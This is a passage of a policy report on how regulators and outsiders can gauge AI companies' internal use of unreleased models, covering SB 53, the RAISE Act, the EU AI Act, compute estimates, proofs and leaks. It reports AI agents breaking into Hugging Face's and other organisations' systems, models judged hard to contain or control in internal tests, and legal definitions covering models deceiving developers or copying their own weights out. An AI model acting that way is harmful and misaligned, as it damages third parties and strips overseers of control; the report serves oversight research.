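Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both the framework and the looser version of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility can be useful when a rule becomes outdated, as rules about AI often do, but it also means that outsiders can't count on the next report to cover the same things as the last.

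### What other companies publish

Anthropic has published far more about its internal use of AI than its competitors are known to have published. The table lists the main known examples and the questions they leave unanswered.

| Company | What it has published | Date | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports on all its models, including one it does not plan to release | February and August 2026 | Much of the evidence on research speed; how many staff use Model 2 |
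| OpenAI | A statement that researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases | 2026 | What the agent decided and how much people checked |
| Google DeepMind | Scores on tests of AI research skills when it releases a model | 2026 | How its own researchers use the models |
| Meta | A description of TestGen-LLM, an in-house tool for extending software tests | By mid-2026 | How much AI contributes to its AI research |
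| xAI | No account of internal use known | To December 2026 | Internal lead, research acceleration and delegation |
| Leading Chinese companies | The weights of many models, but no known account of internal use | To December 2026 | Internal lead, research acceleration and delegation |

"No account known" doesn't prove that a company has published nothing, especially for Chinese companies, whose statements may not have appeared in English. The entries also give different kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind's test scores show how well a released model might do research, while OpenAI's statement about Codex shows that its researchers used AI for a particular job. Neither shows how much of the company's research AI does or how capable its best unreleased model is.

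xAI was not among the four companies that, according to Charnock and colleagues, gave METR access to their strongest in-house models for its May 2026 risk report. The little that is public about xAI concerns how the company organises safety work. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that it has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, which leaves no obvious team to write a risk report.

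Voluntary reporting also gives companies a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's account of its contractor chats led to a headline about 133 million conversations without bioweapon filters. A competitor that had a similar gap and said nothing would have avoided such a headline, and outsiders could not tell whether its safeguards were any better.

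## What the law makes companies report, and to whom

As of late 2026, AI companies have some legal duties in California and the European Union to tell officials about the risks of their most powerful models, including models they use internally. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has had only a voluntary framework since June 2026 and has refused to release information about it.

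| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | US: voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Leading models; criteria not public |
| What triggers a duty | Release, a three-monthly schedule, incidents | Same, plus registration | Placing a model on the market, material changes, incidents | Planned release |
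| What companies must report about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Same | How the model has been used, including to develop other models | Nothing known |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Federal government |
| What the public sees | A general framework, reports on released models, yearly incident figures from 2027 | Same, with incident figures from 2028 | Summaries, where needed to deal with systemic risk | Nothing known |
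| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

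Each of them must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

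The law doesn't set a standard for the framework to meet. Developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by legislative staff for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A framework without binding rules on internal deployment, like the one Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing, can therefore comply.

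A company has to report publicly on a particular model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving outside testers access doesn't count. Anthropic's staff could therefore work with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company had to publish a report, and Anthropic will never have to publish one on Model 2 if it keeps that model in-house.

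The law requires a company to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The company must do this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A short statement that the risk is low might be enough, even if it left out how far ahead the company's unreleased models are, how much they speed up research and how much of their work people check.

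Companies submit the summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and the public can't obtain them through records requests.

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internally used models. Lawmakers made these assessments confidential, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis attributes the changes to opposition to the bill. The California Legislature said in the act that it kept the assessments confidential because publishing them could threaten public safety. Both reasons may have played a part.

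### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and includes catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. A company would therefore not have to report the theft of its best unreleased model as a critical safety incident if nobody had yet been hurt.

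An incident can also count without causing harm if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably don't qualify, because they caused no known injuries and Anthropic attributed them to recklessness rather than deception of the company.

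The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so the deadline gives a company no reason to search its records. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, so even if the law had required a report, the state would not have heard of it before August.

Employees can sometimes tell officials what a company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

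These protections don't cover disclosures to journalists or the public. They also don't cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill, or an ordinary research engineer who notices that nobody checks the AI's work any more. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation, but SB 53 doesn't prohibit a company from having AI do most of its research.

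### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment containing its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident and its clauses on internal use. It leaves out SB 53's whistleblower provisions, but in other ways it is more useful to state officials than SB 53.

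A large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must also renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The registration lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models. The company must send its internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

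Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when they conclude that one has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation.

New York's office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's corresponding clause lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries. This could matter if a summary worried officials who lacked the expertise to judge it and wanted a federal agency's help.

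The office can write rules that require further reporting or publication, so New York could make companies disclose more about internal use without passing another law. Its annual report, due from 2028, must give anonymised incident totals and may include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A Code of Practice details how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

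It is uncertain whether these duties apply to a model that only its developer uses. They start when a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude internal models. But Kwon and Casper, who compared the American and European rules in January 2026, argue that most internal models are covered. The Act also applies to an AI *system* that a company puts into service for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Giving a model tools and connecting it to the company's computers would usually be enough to make it part of one.

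But Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim its AI research is such a process. Regulators could reply that the research is essential because an AI company can't keep selling models without developing new ones. The Act separately exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this second exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models, though they call the key boundaries untested.

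For the models it covers, the Code addresses delegation more directly than either state law. Measure 7.1 requires a Model Report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues object that the Code doesn't specify which facts about internal deployment companies must disclose or make public. A company might comply by writing "Researchers use the model for coding and evaluation," which would not show whether it checks every change or hardly any.

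A company must submit a Model Report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, the AI Office will mainly receive the company's general safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which building a model into an internal system would count as placing it on the market and so should also require a Model Report. Until regulators or courts settle the question, a company has a reason to prefer the reading that requires it to report less.

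The Code defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Under Measure 9.3, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach can include the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if nobody is hurt. The reporting duty also applies before a model is released. An event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would therefore fit the European definition much more easily than California's.

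### Washington

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

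The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what companies submit, what officials test or whether they ask about internal use. Even with full cooperation, officials may see a model later than the company's staff do. Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for 12 days by 8 March, 30 days before the company announced it. For a model like Model 2, which has no release date, a date 30 days before release can't be calculated.

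Congress has considered binding rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without taking part in the evaluation programme, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to participate, without triggering the ban. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would add self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk.

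### Rules built around release

Laws on consumer products usually assume that a company develops a product, tests it and then sells it, so regulators can step in before the sale. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence poorly fits AI that companies use internally. Researchers may try a model on a few experiments and come to rely on it every day while the company is still developing it, without any single moment when they "deploy" it.

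Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that follow from this. Some rules don't make clear whether they apply to internal models. Others require assessments at fixed times, even though internal models change continuously. Regulators also can't find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do.

The first of these gaps is smaller in California and New York than Kwon and Casper suggest. The duty to send summaries applies to *any* assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company can't avoid it by describing the use as limited. Kwon and Casper call it a critical ambiguity that neither state defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company, but the word appears only in a clause requiring the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or starts to use it extensively.

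A company could limit what it reports by assessing little, because it has to summarise only the assessments it makes. It must follow a framework that covers internal use, but it writes the framework itself and can decide how often and how thoroughly to assess the risk.

Under all the binding rules, reports can lag behind changes to a model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February, by training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to disclose. The text of the EU's Code deals with this better, since it lists access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use as possible reasons to update a Model Report. But the company decides whether a change is material. In the American states, officials may have to wait three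 months for the next summary.

The most serious gap is that regulators lack independent information, and the clauses on internal use do little to fix this. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides a way to check a company's summaries against its test results or logs. Officials will learn from New York's registration which companies to ask, but they cannot ask useful questions about a model like Model 2 unless they already know it exists.

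### Which models are large enough

Whether the two state laws apply to a model depends on how much computing power its developer used to train it. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had generally estimated more.

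Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by doing much of the training after the first run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes this later training. If that is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under either law.

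Anthropic is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer. The forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable are above the threshold and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. If he is right, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell California about the risks of using Opus 4.6 internally, though Anthropic covered them in its February risk report.

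No public information shows whether Model 2 is above the threshold. Anthropic's statement was about released models, so outsiders don't know whether the company has to include Model 2 in its summaries to California. Kwon and Casper had warned in January that regulators may need to know a model's training compute to establish that the law applies, but have no power to demand that figure until they have established that the law applies.

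SB 53's wording also leaves unclear how to count computing power. Developers can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate it. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been trained this way using Mythos 5. SB 53 doesn't mention the computing power used to train the larger model or to generate the material. The EU's count is broader, since Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation, and its threshold is lower. A Claude model below California's threshold could therefore easily be above the EU's.

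A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. Stix and colleagues assumed that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations when California passed its law in September 2025 could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, as it does in the fast-takeoff scenario, equally capable models will drop below the threshold even sooner, and the law would miss more of them when knowing about them matters most.

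A company doesn't have to publish a report when it releases a model below the threshold, summarise the risks of the model's internal use or report critical safety incidents, though California encourages it to report incidents anyway. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to frontier models. The whistleblower clauses cover more models because they refer to "foundation models", a category with no minimum size. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a danger from a model below the threshold, even though the company has no duty to report it to the state.

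Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, as ITHome reported in December. California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably also have excluded a break-in that injured nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI have since called for stronger rules. OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

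By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. Training compute is hard for them to verify because companies usually keep the figure secret.

### What officials learn and the public doesn't

By early December 2026, large developers should have sent California several rounds of internal-use summaries, unless they chose a slower schedule. No official summary of these filings is publicly known, and SB 53 doesn't require one. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report, but it has to cover only critical safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may receive the individual incident reports, possibly with trade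 secrets removed.

Confidentiality can make reporting more useful, because a company has less reason to hide how it uses its models if competitors can't read its reports. Officials who receive reports from several companies can compare them, and can also compare a company's private account with its public one. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later use that text to check whether the redaction was justified.

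SB 53 requires only a summary, which might add little to what a company has already published. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave the company's estimate of research acceleration as "less than two." An official with the full private version could have seen how close to two the estimate was, but "less than two" would also have been an accurate summary.

Officials also have limited means to respond. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand the underlying evidence or stop a company from using a model internally. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to report, misleads the state or breaks its own framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that follows its framework and truthfully reports a growing danger has not broken SB 53. California's choices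 still matter elsewhere, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how the state is implementing the law.

California officials may now know more than the public about companies' internal use of AI, but the filings have given outsiders almost no evidence to help them tell a fast takeoff from slow change. Outsiders learned more about research acceleration from Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon reach its own threshold. The public has no way to know whether Anthropic told California the same thing.

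Outsiders also can't infer much from officials' silence. The summaries may be reassuring, too vague to cause concern, or alarming to officials who can't discuss them. Outsiders would probably learn that a filing had worried officials only if those officials took public action.

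## What can be inferred without the companies' help

Besides relying on what companies tell the public or the state, outsiders can test released models, run open-weight ones, estimate how much computing power went into a model, check what unreleased models have produced, and talk to staff. Most of this evidence sets a lower bound on the hidden capabilities of a company's best model, but hardly any of it sets an upper bound.

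Outsiders could check how well the signs had worked in late 2026, when OpenAI (on 22 November) and Anthropic (on 4 December) published figures on models they had not released. According to the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the AECI. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scored 179.4.

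### Released models and open weights

A company's best model is at least as capable as its best product, so the test scores of released models give a lower bound on what its best model can do. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points per year.

This bound lags by however long the company waits to release a model. Anthropic's unreleased September model outscored Fable 5.2, which was still the best model available to customers in early December. By then, Fable 5.2 scored 6.9 points below the best unreleased model. That gap is about six months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, or just over three months if progress is now 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated.

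Test scores can also make two models look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on its index, but that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points lower on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. METR tests public models on the skills that AI research needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are also getting harder to measure.

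Open-weight models set a weaker lower bound on what leading companies can build, but anyone with enough hardware can check it. A leading company with more chips and better data could presumably build something at least as good. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's data run at least to May, so the gap may have changed since.

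Stating the lag in months can give a different impression from stating it in points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, are also about eight points apart. An open-weight model can be four months behind the first closed model to reach its level and still need much longer to catch up with the current leader. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

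All these figures compare open-weight models with *released* closed ones. The lag behind a company's best unreleased model is longer, by however far that model is ahead of the company's released ones. Shlegeris takes the short lag behind released models as a sign that AI companies have few important technical secrets. But he notes that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, so the developers' algorithms may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

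### Estimates of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, an outsider can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If a model uses only some of them at a time, the formula counts only those. Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. Another method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the run used.

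Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes that papers and other sources often don't report training compute directly, and that leading companies usually keep it secret. Epoch AI labels its estimate for the open-weight Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 operations, as "likely". It labels its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, as "speculative", and lists none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

Estimators therefore look for indirect clues. Large models can reproduce more obscure facts than small ones, so researchers at the company Pine AI tested factual recall in 89 open-weight models and used the results to estimate the size of closed ones. Alan D. Thompson, who runs a website that tracks AI models, reports that their estimate for GPT-5.5 is 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, and estimators must still guess the amount of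 training data.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an analysis of Chinese and American models, and called these estimates more speculative than most of its others. The method assumes that a company needs the usual amount of compute to reach a given score, so it overestimates compute if the company has found a much more efficient way to train.

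On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders cannot work out by how much, because Anthropic gave only a ceiling of 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 releases and said that many had used considerably less.

Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate, in a comment on backslashN's post, shows how loosely the clues had constrained the answer. He had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, drawing on the profit margins a company could make from running a model of a given size. After Kaplan's disclosure, he halved his estimate of the chip time and put the parameters in use at any moment at 450 billion, down from 650 billion. To keep the margins plausible, he also assumed that the chips ran less efficiently.

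Overestimating the computation used to train a model misleads outsiders about why models improve. Suppose an outsider estimates that a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but the company used a quarter of that. The outsider will then underestimate the software's efficiency by a factor of four and credit more chips for gains that came from better algorithms.

The mistake matters because AI could make algorithmic progress compound, while chip supply limits progress from extra compute. According to Jiqizhixin, Kaplan wrote that recent gains had come mainly from better algorithms, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. His colleague Sam McCandlish added, ITHome reports, that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs hardly grow. Outsiders can't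 tell from the correction whether people or AI found the better algorithms.

Even a correct figure for pretraining can miss much of a model's improvement. Epoch AI writes that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, but that companies now rely heavily on later training and on data made by other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

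Outsiders also learned of a change of pace at OpenAI only about nine months after it began. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since roughly February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The size of the change is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. According to Jiqizhixin, METR also found that OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up as much.

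Total spending sets only a very loose upper bound on training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour for a chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic could have paid for about 70 such runs that quarter, so outsiders can infer little from its budget about how large its biggest run was, and even less about what the resulting model can do.

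Spending is more useful for studying research acceleration. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and for running models. Such estimates could help test Tadepalli's argument that extra compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. But a total for research doesn't show how the compute was divided among experiments, the main training runs and AI agents writing code.

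### Proofs by unreleased models

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that he had used an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

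A proof is unusually good evidence of hidden capability because outsiders can check it completely without access to the model or trust in the company. No released model was known to be capable of proving anything like the Riemann Hypothesis, but outsiders now know that at least one unreleased model can do so with an expert's help. How much help it needed is harder to establish. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed, what they cost, or how well Claude would do ordinary work.

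On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Most announcements of this kind don't include the number of problems attempted.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. Someone who knew only about the 372 successes might have wrongly thought that it usually solves open problems. The 9% figure depends on which problems OpenAI chose and how much progress it counted, so it isn't a general success rate. The model mostly had one prompt per problem, and more attempts might have raised the figure.

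Companies decide which results to announce and when, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model's great proof also doesn't show that it is equally capable elsewhere. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. AI research has no such check for choosing which experiment to run next, so outsiders can infer little from the proofs about how much faster the companies' own research is going.

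### The Hugging Face breach

On 11 July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which shut it out two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models, which it had been testing, had carried out the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model.

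Hugging Face had more evidence than outsiders usually get. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model the agent was using. The public learned that an unreleased model was involved only when OpenAI admitted it, ten days after the break-in. Eight days after that admission, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with how little OpenAI had published.

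The breach sets a lower bound on what the models could do. It is a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use, because for the test OpenAI had weakened their refusals to help with attacks. It also provides rare evidence about how the models were supervised, since the victim, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion.

Outsiders learn of an incident like this only if a model reaches someone else's systems and either the victim or the company notices. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. A count of known incidents is therefore too low, and a month with no known incidents is little evidence that companies were not running powerful models.

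### Leaks and anonymous staff

Staff know things that outsiders have no other way to learn, and what they say can reach the public months or years before official figures do. Around the end of 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that the three leading AI companies were disappointed with their recent large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described these reports at the time. OpenAI's loss figures, published almost two years later, support the leak. Mowshowitz observes that the figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

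The leak was accurate about one part of AI development but didn't show how the field as a whole was doing. Anyone who concluded from it that AI progress was about to stall was wrong. OpenAI was making large gains by training its models to reason, and in 2026 pretraining sped up as well.

Well-connected outsiders get a steadier but selective supply of information from personal contacts. Shlegeris says that the safety researchers he knows usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, though other researchers sometimes let slip what seem to be important secrets. He guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what separates an outsider like him from the company's chief executive, so even a sincere source may be missing a good deal.

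The most alarming account so far is Mills's article of 24 November, which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The article includes no test scores, dates or incident counts.

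OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the companies have much stronger models than they have released.

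With this many sources, the worry is very unlikely to be invented or confined to one disgruntled team. But readers can't tell how common it is among thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't tell how many sources had used the models themselves and how many were repeating colleagues. Mills says some of the people who described the debate work outside the two companies. "Far more powerful" has no agreed meaning, and "impossible to control" could describe one test or many.

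Ten days later, Kaplan's figures let outsiders check the claim of a sizeable lead, but only for Anthropic. Its best internal model was 6.9 AECI points ahead of its best released one, more than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The sources were right about the lead, though three to six months of progress may be less than some readers had imagined. For OpenAI, outsiders know only that an unreleased November model had a lower pretraining loss, which can't be reliably converted into a measure of capability. The claims about control, which matter more for judging danger, remain unchecked.

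### Why delegation is the hardest to see

A finished model scores the same whether people or AI wrote its training code and chose the experiments. Outsiders also can't tell from a proof or a large bill for chips how much of a company's research AI is doing, or whether anyone reads the results. Apart from what the companies publish, they have to rely on occasional incidents and staff who talk. Forecasters can combine the signs in the table, but that doesn't fill the gaps in its last column.

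| Outside sign | Internal lead | Research acceleration | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Lower bound on the best model, late by the time to release | Pace of released models, but not its cause | Nothing |
| Open-weight models | Weaker lower bound, several months further behind | Little, since developers may copy others' progress | Nothing |
| Estimates of training compute | Unreliable | Estimates that are too high hide progress in algorithms | Nothing |
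| Spending on compute | Loose upper bound on training compute, none on capability | Rough limit on compute for experiments | Nothing |
| Mathematical results | Lower bound on peak ability in one field | Very little | Nothing |
| Incidents | Existence of an unreleased model and a lower bound on one ability | Nothing | Rare glimpses of poorly supervised runs |
| Leaks and anonymous staff | That a lead exists, seldom its size | Impressions | Anecdotes |

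## How missing information distorts judgments about which scenario is under way

Many of the gaps in outsiders' evidence bias forecasts in a known direction, whereas random gaps would only make them less certain. Companies publish late, choose which results to show and redact some of what they publish, and their staff probably overrate how much AI helps them. An observer who knows the direction of each bias can partly correct for it.

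### Six distortions

| Distortion | How it usually changes the apparent danger |
|---|---|
| Delay | Smaller, especially when progress is speeding up |
| Selective release | Smaller when companies hold models back, larger when they publicise only their best results |
| Redaction | Less certain |
| Saturated tests | Smaller, and less certain |
| Inflated self-reports | Larger |
| Reliance on Anthropic, which discloses most | Larger if its rivals are slower, smaller if they are faster but say less |

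The same delay hides more progress when models improve faster. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 AECI points a year, six-month-old information leaves out about 7 points of progress, and at 1.9 times that pace it leaves out about 13. Occasionally a delay makes things look worse than they are, because the company has already fixed the problem. When Anthropic disclosed that its contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters, the filters had already been working for four months.

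Selective release can mislead in both directions. A company that keeps its best model in-house looks less advanced than it is. But someone who knows Anthropic's unreleased research model only from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis it found under Levent Alpöge's guidance could easily overestimate how well it does ordinary research.

The effect of a redaction depends on what readers assume it hides. In August, people who read that AI had sped up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have guessed too low a speedup. In November, Mowshowitz suspected that METR's redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published part. A sceptic could suspect the opposite, and neither can check. Unless readers have another reason to think the hidden evidence is alarming, they should widen their range of estimates without shifting its centre.

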